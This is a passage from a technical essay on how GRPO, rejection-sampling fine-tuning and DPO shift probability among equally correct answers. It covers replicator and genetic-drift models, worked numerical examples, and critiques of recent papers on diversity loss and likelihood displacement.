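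In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) conclude instead that STaR lets the leading answer take over while GRPO preserves the shares. Their conclusion differs because they give STaR a score that rises with an answer's own probability, give GRPO a score that does not, and use natural gradient ascent for both. Natural gradient ascent on any h(ρ) would keep the ratio constant, unlike ordinary gradient ascent. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two methods of ascent.

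### The path from 60/30/10

Two quantities stay constant along the curve, which makes it possible to work out the whole path for the four-answer example without simulating it. One is the sum of all the logits, because the upward pushes on correct answers exactly balance the downward pushes on wrong ones. The other is the difference between exp(−z_a) and exp(−z_b) for any two correct answers. To see why, differentiate:

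d/dt exp(−z_a) = −h′(ρ)(1 − ρ) × p_a exp(−z_a)

The product p_a exp(−z_a) is 1 divided by the sum of exp(z) over all answers, so exp(−z) falls at the same rate for every correct answer.

Take the starting logits to be the logarithms of the starting probabilities. Then exp(−z) starts at 3.33 for A, 6.67 for B and 20 for C. If u is the current value for A, the values for B and C are u + 3.33 and u + 16.67, and the shares are in the proportions

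1/u : 1/(u + 3.33) : 1/(u + 16.67)

As training pushes u towards zero, the first term grows without limit, while the second can't exceed 0.30 and the third can't exceed 0.06. Because the logits have a constant sum, the term for D is 0.001125 × u(u + 3.33)(u + 16.67). At u = 0.40, the four terms are 2.50, 0.268, 0.059 and 0.029. The correct answers make up 2.83 of the total of 2.86, so accuracy is 99%, and A has 88% of the probability on correct answers.

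| Accuracy | Shares of A / B / C | Probability of B | Probability of C | Effective number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 2.45 |
| 75% | 66.8 / 25.7 / 7.4 | 0.193 | 0.056 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 74.3 / 20.5 / 5.3 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 2.01 |
| 95% | 79.2 / 16.7 / 4.0 | 0.159 | 0.038 | 1.85 |
| 99% | 88.5 / 9.5 / 2.1 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 1.51 |
| 99.9% | 95.8 / 3.5 / 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 1.21 |

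B gains probability at first, because D still has plenty of probability to lose. Later B loses more than it gained, even though the checker always accepts it. Most of the loss in variety comes late. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% lowers the effective number by 0.2, while raising it from 95% to 99.9% lowers it by more than 0.6. If real training followed this path, stopping a little early would keep much of the variety and lose only a little accuracy.

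A's share of the probability reaches 100% only in the limit, as the error rate approaches zero. Near that limit, B's share is roughly 1.2 times the square root of the error rate, so the error rate has to fall a hundredfold for B's share to fall tenfold.

The methods do differ in speed. With the same learning rate and exact gradients, reaching 99% accuracy takes about 64 units of training time under REINFORCE, 60 under RFT and 12 under GRPO. GRPO would therefore look much more concentrated than RFT after a fixed number of steps, but identical to it at the same accuracy. This comparison applies only to RFT that draws fresh samples at every step, not to one-off RFT.

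### How much depends on the assumptions

The worked example assumes one logit per answer, exact expectations instead of samples, and a single wrong answer. It leaves out clipping, any KL penalty and the details of the optimiser.

The concentration is milder in this example because there is only one wrong answer. Suppose the 0.50 on D is split evenly among 17 wrong answers, which is still far fewer than a language model can give. When accuracy reaches 99%, A's share is then 99% instead of 88%, and B's is 0.8%. Each wrong answer is now rare and is pushed down only weakly, so more of the improvement has to come from raising the correct logits, which favours A.

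The assumption of one logit per answer is harder to assess, because the result depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose strategy A has 300 equally likely wordings and strategy B has 10. If every wording has its own logit, each wording of A has probability 0.001 and each wording of B has 0.015. B then overtakes A, although the policy starts out using A twice as often. The rule favours the strategy with the most probability per adjustable logit, which need not be the most common one. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each type of solution one logit, which they describe as a deliberate simplification. In a real network, different wordings and different prompts share parameters, so neither version is accurate.

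The effect could also depend on the optimiser. Adam, which most developers use, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the gradients were exact and each answer had its own logit, this would largely cancel the factor p_a and leave the shares almost unchanged. It's unclear how much of this cancellation would remain when answers depend on the same parameters.

### What happens in finite groups

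In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang argue that sampling creates a feedback loop, in which answers that are already likely are sampled more often and so reinforced more. The objective gives the same score to every policy that makes no errors, so they argue that sampling and updating together determine which of these policies training produces.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the logit of a correct answer changes by the learning rate η times the advantage of a correct output, A⁺, times the number of copies of that answer in the group. A group of K outputs contains Kp_a copies of answer a on average. For two correct answers, this gives the theorem by Lochab and colleagues on diverging ratios:

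expected change in ln(p_a/p_b) = η × A⁺ × K × (p_a − p_b)

In large groups A⁺ is close to √((1 − ρ)/ρ), and the theorem becomes the GRPO case of the log-ratio formula above, apart from a factor of K, which appears because the contributions are summed, not averaged. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the drift increases as the gap widens, but this is true only while A⁺ stays the same. Along the worked path, GRPO's rate for A against B rises from 0.15 at the start to about 0.18 at 75% accuracy, then falls to 0.08 at 99% because A⁺ shrinks faster than the gap grows.

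Suppose a group of eight samples contains two copies of A, one of B, none of C and five of D. Each correct output has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logits of A, B and D change by +0.26, +0.13 and −0.39, while the logit of C, which was not sampled, stays the same. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.41, 0.18, 0.053 and 0.36.

C's share falls from 10% to 8.2%, but its probability rises slightly, from 0.050 to 0.053, because D loses more probability than A and B gain. An unsampled answer's share falls whenever the group reinforces other correct answers, but its probability need not fall while the model still makes many errors. Lochab and colleagues' statement that an unsampled answer loses probability after the update therefore does not always hold.

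### The sampling threshold

An answer with probability p appears at least once in a group of K samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is approximately Kp when p is far below 1/K. In groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 12.5% (1/K) appears in 66% of groups, one at 5% appears in 34%, and one at 1% appears in 8%. Lochab and colleagues argue that an answer with probability far below 1/K receives effectively no gradient and cannot recover.

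When a rare correct answer appears alongside some errors, it gets the same advantage as any other correct output, so "cannot recover" is too strong as a mathematical claim. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that the expected size of the update to an answer's logit is at most a constant times p(1 − p). This limit shrinks steadily as the answer becomes rarer, with no sudden change at 1/K. The threshold describes how long it takes for an answer to appear again. On average, a 1% answer appears about once every 13 groups of eight, and a 0.1% answer about once every 125.

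In practice, training may end before an unlikely answer is ever sampled. Lochab and colleagues trained their language models with eight samples per prompt in each of two passes over the data. An answer whose probability stayed at 1% would have had a 15% chance of appearing at least once in those 16 samples.

But if each prompt contributes to only two updates, as in this schedule, an answer's lead on that prompt has almost no time to compound through the feedback loop. Any compounding would have to happen across prompts, through the parameters they share. For example, reinforcing algebra on one problem could make the model more likely to try algebra on the next. This is plausible, but a derivation with separate logits can't establish it.

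### A simulation with three correct outputs

Lochab and colleagues also simulated the loop in a setting simple enough to observe every probability. Their policy had 20 possible outputs, each with its own logit, and three of them were correct. They ran GRPO for 300 steps from three starting splits of probability among the correct outputs, with five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which one came to dominate | Final entropy within the correct set, as a share of its maximum | Equivalent effective number |
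|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader, in all five runs | 16% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader, in all five runs | 32% | 1.4 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given | Not given |

The total probability of the correct outputs stayed high throughout, so the policy lost variety without becoming less accurate.

The first two rows match the formula. With an equal start, the expected update is the same for all three outputs, so a policy that followed it exactly would keep each at one third. But this balance is unstable. Once a group contains, by chance, an extra copy of one correct output, that output gains a lead, and later updates enlarge it.

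The early leader won all five runs, which is modest evidence that a small head start determines the winner. A leader with only an 80% chance of winning each run would still win all five about a third of the time. The simulation also assumes one logit per output, so it can confirm the arithmetic of the loop but not whether language models have such a loop.

### Group size in trained language models

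d'Aliberti and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. They built ModeBench, a set of problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, where the checker also identifies which solution the model found. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct outputs for the same problem are different solutions. After training Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of problem, they found less variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. The feedback loop predicts this, but so do other explanations.

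Changing the group size is a more specific test. On the exact path, larger groups should not change the shares at a given accuracy. If rare solutions disappear mainly because groups miss them, larger groups should preserve more of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the group size from 16 outputs to 24 without changing the number of updates. The chance that two correct outputs differed rose from 0.004 to 0.008 on average, but the change was indistinguishable from zero in every kind of problem.

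This is only weak evidence against the sampling threshold as the main cause. The larger groups lowered the threshold only from about 6% to 4%, and the runs with 16 outputs had lost nearly all their variety by the end. A better test would use groups several times larger and take measurements early in training.

In the four-answer example, the chance that two correct outputs differ starts at 0.54. On the exact path, it falls to 0.004 only when the error rate is about two in a million. If the wrong half is split among 17 answers, an error rate of about 0.2% is enough. So the single-prompt calculation can produce concentration this severe, but only on prompts that the policy has almost completely solved. The trained models solved just 44% of the test problems within eight attempts. That is compatible with the 0.004 figure because the measure of variety covers only problems with enough correct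 outputs to compare, and some of those may well have been close to solved. Plotting the shares against accuracy for each prompt during training would be a direct check.

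## The view that chance picks the winner among equally good answers

With ordinary gradient ascent on logits, A predictably wins in the four-answer example because it starts ahead and receives larger updates than B and C. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse GRPO with natural gradient ascent, which removes this advantage. GRPO updates then favour no correct answer on average, and the answers' shares of probability change only because each batch happens to contain more of some answers than of others.

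If updates favour the leader, A should win nearly every run, whereas if chance decides, A should win about 60% of runs, B about 30% and C about 10%.

### The replicator equation

Natural gradient ascent looks for the direction that raises the objective most for a given change in the distribution. It measures the squared length of a small step as the sum of (change in pᵢ)²/pᵢ, so moving 0.01 of probability costs more for a rare answer than for a common one. With this measure, the steepest direction is

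dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (φᵢ − average φ)

where the score φᵢ is the rate at which the objective rises with pᵢ, and the average weights each answer by its probability. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. There φ is fitness, and a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. The average cancels when one compares two answers:

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = φᵢ − φⱼ

If the objective is an increasing function h(ρ) of accuracy, the score is h′(ρ) for every correct answer and zero for every wrong one. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give GRPO a score of this form. The ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers therefore stays constant. In the example, A, B and C all grow by the same percentage while D shrinks, and the policy approaches 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This is also the error-free policy that drifts least from the reference, although the equation has no penalty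 for drift.

This result holds however the outputs are grouped. If the probability ratio between each pair of correct outputs stays the same, so does the ratio between any two sets of correct outputs, and it makes no difference whether a strategy has 10 wordings or 300. Under the logit formula, the number of wordings does change the result.

But the equation doesn't correct random changes in the shares either. If an unlucky batch changes them from 60/30/10 to 65/27/8, training continues from the new values.

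### Where the noise comes from

In the earlier group of eight samples, with two copies of A, one of B and five of D, each correct output has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies these advantages by the learning rate and adds them to the logits, while natural gradient ascent adds them, to a first approximation, to the probabilities. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average over the group, natural gradient ascent raises A's probability by 0.1 × 1.29 × 2/8 = 0.032 and B's by 0.016, leaves C's unchanged and lowers D's by 0.048. C's share of the probability on correct outputs therefore falls from 10% to 9.1%.

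Another group might contain C and raise its share. Over many groups, each answer appears in proportion to its probability, so on average the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same percentage. Adding the same amounts to logits instead multiplies a likely answer's probability by a larger factor than a rare one's.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model the luck of the batch separately from the expected update. A batch of B outputs contains each answer with some frequency, and the difference between that frequency and the answer's probability is the noise. It averages zero, and its expected squared size is

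(1 − Σ pᵢ²) / B

Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical size of the noise. Two independent draws from the policy differ with probability 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is 0.54 for the correct answers in the example.

The learning rate η matters even more than the batch size B. The noise in each update is multiplied by η, so the expected probability that two draws differ falls by a fraction η²/B at each step. At η = 0.01 and B = 16, halving that probability would take about 110,000 steps. The paper's theorem on very small steps retains the noise by assuming that η/B approaches a positive number as η approaches zero. This is impossible because B is at least 1, so η/B must also approach zero. Under this model, chance matters only if the steps are fairly large or training is very long.

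### The simplest case: refitting to N samples

Repeated RFT can take very large steps. Suppose that in each round the developer samples until there are N correct outputs, then refits the policy exactly, so that each answer's new probability is its frequency among those N outputs. After the first round the policy makes no errors, so the filter removes nothing, and later rounds change only how probability is divided among the correct answers.

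This is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of N copies from the one before. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses it to describe models trained on earlier models' output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves the equivalence for a unigram model, which gives each word a fixed probability regardless of context.

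The speed of the loss follows from a short argument. Draw two outputs from the refitted policy. With probability 1/N, both are copies of the same training sample, and they agree. Otherwise they are copies of two different samples, which differ as often as two draws from the old policy did. So each round multiplies the expected chance that two correct draws differ by

1 − 1/N

With N = 8, it falls from 0.54 to an average of about 0.14 across runs in ten rounds, by which point some runs have lost all variety while others still have two or three answers. It halves roughly every five rounds at N = 8, every 44 at N = 64 and every 693 at N = 1,000.

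An answer can disappear in one round. The probability that eight correct samples contain no C is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If that happens, C's probability becomes exactly zero and C cannot return in later rounds, so every run eventually ends with a single answer.

An answer's chance of winning equals its starting share. Each round leaves A's expected share unchanged, so its average over many runs stays at 60%. Every run ends with A at either 0% or 100%, so the average can be 60% only if A wins 60% of the runs. By the same reasoning, B wins 30% and C wins 10%.

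One-off RFT goes through this process once. With 50 correct samples, the expected chance that two correct draws differ falls by 2%, from 0.54 to 0.53, and then falls no further.

A neural network doesn't reproduce its training frequencies exactly. When Gilestro ran the same loop with trained networks, recurrent and feedforward sequence generators gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image autoencoder produced its most common outputs disproportionately often and lost variety faster than predicted, going from thirty modes to one within fifteen generations. If language models behave like the sequence generators, the calculation above overstates the loss. These experiments used no checker or prompts, so they don't show which case applies to RFT.

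Gilestro also calculates the effect of adding m samples from a fixed source in every generation. When N is large, variety settles at a fraction 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's, so one added sample preserves two thirds of it. The formula also applies to RFT if the source is the reference model, filtered for correctness. In the example, adding one such sample to the eight from the current policy would keep the average chance that two correct draws differ near 0.35, instead of letting it fall to zero.

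### GRPO's noise fades as errors disappear

The noise that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add does not depend on the rewards, but in GRPO it should. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, even if it contains seven copies of answer A and one of answer B. The probabilities of A and B therefore stop drifting at random once the policy makes no errors.

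The size of this effect can be worked out for the natural-gradient path. In a group of G outputs with S correct, the squared advantage of each correct output is (G − S)/S. Together, the S correct outputs contribute G − S to the variance of the shares, which is the number of errors in the group. Averaged over groups, one update lowers the chance that two correct draws differ by a fraction of about

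η² (1 − ρ) / (G ρ²)

Accuracy meanwhile rises by about η√(ρ(1 − ρ)) per update. The losses add up to 2η/(3G) as accuracy goes from 50% to 100%. That rise takes about π/(2η) updates, so the total loss is close to 1 divided by the number of outputs sampled in those updates. If a prompt needs 20 groups of eight, the chance that two correct draws differ falls by less than 1%, from 0.54 to 0.536. With two groups of eight, it would fall by about 7%, although the approximation is rough for so few updates.

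With an accurate checker, neutral drift on a single prompt is far too weak to make GRPO concentrate probability on one answer. Drift might still accumulate across prompts through shared parameters, but the calculation for one prompt doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

Repeated RFT, by contrast, keeps sampling and refitting after the last error is gone, and loses another 1/N of its variety each round. Pure drift therefore describes repeated RFT better than it describes GRPO.

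### The simulations of drift

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their account on a policy with 12 possible outputs, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. They ran each setting five times for 5,000 steps. They counted a run as fixed when one output had at least 75% of the probability and its strategy had at least 90%. With batches of 16, GRPO's median time to fixation was about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, no run reached fixation within 5,000 steps. STaR collapsed almost immediately.

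Fixation is slower with larger batches, as expected under drift. But the GRPO rule printed in the paper could not have produced these results, because it multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor at each step and does not depend on the sampled batch. Under that rule, the relative shares of the correct outputs would stay constant, or slowly even out when the small entropy bonus is switched on.

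The paper's general noise model doesn't fit the reported times either. At the stated learning rate of 0.15 and a batch size of 16, the chance that two draws differ would halve about every 490 steps. By step 4,700 it would be about 0.1% of its starting value, so nearly all runs would have fixed on one answer much earlier.

The researchers also ran a version closer to real GRPO, which samples a group of m outputs and updates logits. In that version the expected change in ln(p_a/p_b) per step is

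η × (1 − 1/m) × (1 − ρ) × (p_a − p_b)

This is positive whenever a is the more likely answer, so this version systematically favors whichever answer is already ahead. If the reported times came from these runs, they are not evidence of neutral drift. The simulations show that batch size affects the speed of fixation, but they don't show whether the winning answer won by chance or because of a systematic advantage.

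The simulation from *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* is more informative, because the initial leader won all ten runs that had an unequal start. Under neutral drift, the leader would have a 57% chance of winning each of the five runs that started at 4 : 2 : 1 and a 41% chance in each of the five that started at 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, so it would win all ten in only about one of every 1,500 repeats of the experiment. GRPO with separate logits and ordinary gradient ascent is therefore not neutral. Different answers won when the runs started level, which suggests that chance decides only between close competitors.

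### Whether STaR and GRPO really differ

The diversity decay theorem of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predicts that STaR, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is "winner-takes-all", meaning that the most likely correct answer is certain to take over. It predicts that GRPO favors no correct answer over another, but that random noise eventually concentrates probability on one or a few. DPO is predicted to even out the probabilities of correct answers. If the theorem is right, GRPO would be a better choice than rejection sampling for a developer who wants variety.

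The difference comes from the scores. Unlike GRPO's, STaR's score for a correct answer is its own share of the correct set, p_a/ρ, less the average score, and the replicator equation then gives

d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b)/ρ

The paper defines this score and does not derive it from what STaR maximises. Suppose an error-free policy splits its probability 60/30/10 among answers A, B and C. Unlimited samples from this policy would contain the answers in the same proportions, so fitting them would return the same policy. The expected gradient is zero, whether one uses logits or the natural gradient. Under the equation, however, A's lead over B grows at a rate of 0.3, and A eventually takes all the probability. Any concentration from this starting point must instead come from finite samples, and chance would determine which answer wins.

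The score also fails a test in the paper's appendix. Scores can be the gradient of an objective only if slightly raising B's probability changes A's score by as much as raising A's probability by the same amount changes B's score, with a wrong answer losing the probability in both cases. For the STaR score, A's score changes by −p_a/ρ² and B's by −p_b/ρ² per unit of probability, which are −1.2 and −0.6 at the start of the example. So when the correct answers are unequally likely and some errors remain, no objective has this score as its natural gradient. This contradicts the paper's claim that STaR, GRPO and DPO are special cases of one objective.

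The score appears to count an answer's probability twice. The term p_a/ρ already includes the effect of a likely answer supplying more of the training data, and the replicator equation then multiplies the score by p_a again. Ordinary gradient ascent on logits does contain a second factor of p_a, but it contains one for GRPO too. Davis and Recht showed that repeated RFT and GRPO both maximize increasing functions of accuracy, so treating them alike removes the contrast between them. The table gives the growth rate of ln(p_a/p_b) for two correct answers in large groups.

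| Method | Natural gradient | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated RFT | 0 | (p_a − p_b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ |
| GRPO | 0 | (p_a − p_b) × √((1 − ρ)/ρ) |

With the natural gradient, neither RFT nor GRPO has an expected preference among equally good answers, but with the logit gradient, both favour the leader. At an accuracy of 50%, A's lead over B then grows at 0.15 under both methods. If accuracy were 99% and the shares still 60/30/10, it would grow at 0.003 under RFT and 0.03 under GRPO. The STaR score gives 0.30 in both cases. The theorem's contrast between STaR and GRPO therefore comes mostly from measuring their steps in different ways.

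The original STaR does concentrate its training data, but for a simpler reason. It always takes the most likely next token, so each round's data contain a single solution to each problem. The theorem doesn't model this way of choosing tokens. In the paper's simulation of the STaR procedure, the policy instead samples at random until it finds a correct output.

### Selection and drift in one model

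Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe GRPO as natural selection with genetic drift added. They sort outputs into recurring ways of reasoning and give each a logit. Their equation for the share s_a of a correct answer, with a perfect checker and many samples, is

ds_a/dt = η √(ρ(1 − ρ)) × s_a × (s_a − Σ s²)

where the sum runs over the correct answers. An answer gains share only if its share is above the sum of the squared shares. In the example that sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so A gains while B and C lose. The threshold rises as A grows, and in the end only the initial leader stays above it. A close second can gain for a while first. With shares of 40/35/25 the threshold is 0.345, so the runner-up grows slightly before it starts to shrink.

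The same model also produces neutrality under a different update step. The softmax turns a small change in the logits into a change in the probabilities through a matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Ordinary gradient ascent applies this matrix to the advantages twice, once in computing the gradient and once in converting the new logits to probabilities. Rad and colleagues also consider a step that maximises the expected advantage minus KL(new policy‖current policy)/η. This step applies the matrix only once and yields the replicator equation, so equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. Both steps use GRPO's advantages. Rad and colleagues call the second version GRPO with KL regularisation, but its KL term measures distance from the current policy, whereas the usual penalty measures drift from the reference model.

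Finite groups add noise to either version. The noise's typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, and Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift. Over many groups, it can overturn a small lead but rarely a large one. In a group of eight, A appears on average 1.2 more times than B, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so B often gets the larger push in a single group. If the probabilities stayed the same for ten groups, A's expected lead would be 12 copies with a standard deviation of about 6, and B would rarely be ahead. But if A had started at 0.23 and B at 0.22, the expected lead after ten groups would be only 0.8 copies, with the same standard deviation. Chance would decide which answer led, and logit updates would then enlarge the lead.

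Checker errors give chance a larger role. Rad and colleagues suggest that reward noise and the scaling of advantages mainly change the strength of the drift by a moderate factor. With a perfect checker, this isn't true near full accuracy, where the factor is about (1 − ρ)/ρ and goes to zero. It is closer to true when the checker sometimes rejects correct outputs. Suppose the policy makes no errors but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of its outputs. Then 34% of groups of eight contain both accepted and rejected outputs, and each of these groups moves probability towards whichever answers happened to pass. In this case, neither type of gradient favours any answer on average, but the answers' shares of probability keep changing at random. Imperfect unit tests for code could have this effect. But if a test rejects one correct solution more often than another, the rewards are no longer equal, and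 training favours the solution that passes more often.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with simulated checker errors, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. A perfect checker raised accuracy on new problems by 8.0 percentage points, and one that accepted half of all outputs at random raised it by 0.6. They measured accuracy but not the variety of solutions. Repeating the random-checker run many times and recording each solution's share of the outputs would be a good test of drift in a real language model. All outputs have the same expected reward in such a run, so if the initially most common solution tended to win more often than its starting share, the update rule would have to be the cause.

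## Whether DPO evens out probabilities or pushes them elsewhere

Unlike GRPO and repeated RFT, ordinary DPO trains on stored pairs, so an answer's current probability has no effect on how often it appears in training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that DPO therefore moves correct answers towards equal probability. In experiments with language models, both outputs in a pair more often lose probability to outputs outside the pair.

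### The case for equalisation

In the model that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use for DPO, each correct answer with probability p has the score

g(ln p) = 1 − σ(β(ln p − ℓ₀))

where ℓ₀ is a fixed reference level. Wrong answers have the score −g. For two correct answers, the replicator equation gives

d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = g(ln p_a) − g(ln p_b)

Since g falls as p rises, the rarer answer gains on the more common one until the two are equal. With β = 1 and ℓ₀ = ln 0.25, the scores of A, B and C at the start of the four-answer example are 0.45, 0.63 and 0.83, so C grows fastest. At β = 0.1 they are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, and the probabilities even out much more slowly.

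The function g looks like the σ factor in the DPO gradient, but the model leaves out pairs, and therefore how often A, B and C each appear against D. It also uses the same ℓ₀ for every answer, which amounts to a reference model that assigns all answers the same probability. DPO compares each output with its own reference probability. If ln π₀(y) replaces ℓ₀, A, B and C all start with a score of one half, and two correct answers have equal scores whenever both have grown by the same factor. The equation then restores the 60/30/10 split instead of an equal one. This agrees with DPO's optimum, which keeps the reference ratio between equally good answers.

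The paper's simulation used the same 12 outputs as its GRPO runs. Under the DPO rule, the three correct strategies soon had similar probabilities and the wrong outputs had almost none. But unlike DPO's loss, this rule gives each correct output a score of −ln(its frequency in the batch), so rare outputs score higher. It also replaces a frequency of zero with 10⁻¹². A correct output that is missing from a batch of 16 therefore scores 27.6, compared with 2.8 for one that appears once. At the paper's learning rate, the update multiplies the missing output's probability by 63 before rescaling the total to one.

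A second version of the simulation drew pairs and updated logits, using a preference model that allows ties. This model makes a tie most likely when the two outputs have equal probability, so counting two correct answers as tied moves their probabilities closer together. The researchers tuned the step size, the number of pairs and the tie setting to make these updates resemble the first version's, so the agreement between the two versions is not independent support. Standard DPO has no ties. If a developer labelled pairs of correct answers by coin flip, the expected loss would be lowest at a margin of zero, where A is still twice as likely as B.

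### The update on a single pair

Give each answer its own logit z. The softmax's normalising term cancels in the margin, which becomes the chosen logit minus the rejected logit, plus a constant. One gradient step with learning rate η therefore raises the chosen logit by

δ = ηβσ(−β × margin)

lowers the rejected logit by δ, and leaves every other logit alone. For small δ, the log-probabilities change as follows:

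- chosen answer: +δ(1 − p_c + p_r)
- rejected answer: −δ(1 + p_c − p_r)
- every other answer: δ(p_r − p_c)

The first expression is always positive, so the chosen answer gains probability. Answers that were neither chosen nor rejected gain probability while the rejected answer is more likely than the chosen one, and lose probability once the rejected answer is less likely. These answers all change by the same percentage, so the ratio of B to C stays at 3 to 1.

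If training on "A over D" continues until the margin is 2, A's logit rises by 1 and D's falls by 1, giving A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.68, 0.13, 0.04 and 0.15. Accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, but A's share of the correct set also rises, from 60% to 80%, only because A was in the pair. Nothing in the update makes the shares more equal. If A, B and C each appeared in equally many pairs against D, they would receive equal pushes and keep their 60/30/10 shares. Extra pairs for A would favour A, so the result depends heavily on how developers sample the pairs.

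The chosen answer is also guaranteed to gain probability when outputs have many tokens, provided that every combination of preceding text and next token has its own logit. Any opening that the two outputs share cancels out of the margin. At the first token where they differ, the update raises the chosen token's logit relative to all others. After that, the preceding texts differ, so the update raises the probability of each remaining token in the chosen output. Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen output becomes less likely even though the loss falls, must therefore come from parameters that different tokens or contexts share.

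For a model with any parameters, a small step changes ln π(chosen) in proportion to

|∇ln π(chosen)|² − ∇ln π(chosen) · ∇ln π(rejected)

The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen output's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected output's. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient is long enough, the side effect outweighs the direct one.

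Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed the product of the two gradients for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B and found it positive for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of model-written answers ranked by GPT-4. A positive product slows the rise in the chosen output's probability, but lowers that probability only when the product exceeds the first term. A single step on one pair would therefore make its own chosen output less likely for at most 71.4% of these pairs. Some pairs contain nearly identical answers, including one in which both the chosen and the rejected answer are "Female."

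### When the chosen and rejected outputs are similar

The name "likelihood displacement" comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for the effect in the simplest setting they could build, where each prompt contained a statement and the model answered with one token to show whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

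| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Other tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
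| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples or the fine-tuning before DPO. These runs had one example and one output token, and Razin and colleagues saw similar drops in models without the initial fine-tuning, so none of those causes is necessary for a drop. The largest drop, in Llama-3-8B, is one of the least harmful, because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and use "catastrophic" for cases where the probability goes to much worse outputs, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

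They explain this by how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the preceding text into a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's list of weights, called its unembedding vector. To raise "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector along the difference between their two unembedding vectors. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding vector points in that direction.

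Suppose one direction in this space runs from "no" to "yes", with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If the hidden vector moves by 1 in that direction and the unembedding vectors stay fixed, the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by 1, −1 and −1.5. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 then become 0.46, 0.52 and 0.02. The loss has gone down because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 17 to 28, but most of the probability that "No" lost has gone to "Yes".

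For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at all positions of the chosen output, giving H_c, and do the same for the rejected output, giving H_r. Their similarity score is

H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen output's probability. The researchers tested this by training three models on sets of 512 pairs, each from a different range of scores. Chosen outputs lost more probability at higher scores and gained probability at the lowest scores. Edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. However, the score partly measures length. Hidden vectors from the same model nearly always have positive products, so a long rejected output raises the score even when its content is quite different from the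 chosen output's.

In their largest experiment, they trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model generated two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also raised it, but by less.

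Both responses came from the model itself, so displacement can happen without the unlikely, externally written outputs common in preference datasets. The mixture of pairs also resembles a reasoning dataset that ranks one correct solution above another. When a checker labels the solutions, the chosen one is correct and the rejected one wrong, but the two may still share most of their steps. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that displaced probability is more dangerous when few responses are correct.

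### The squeezing effect

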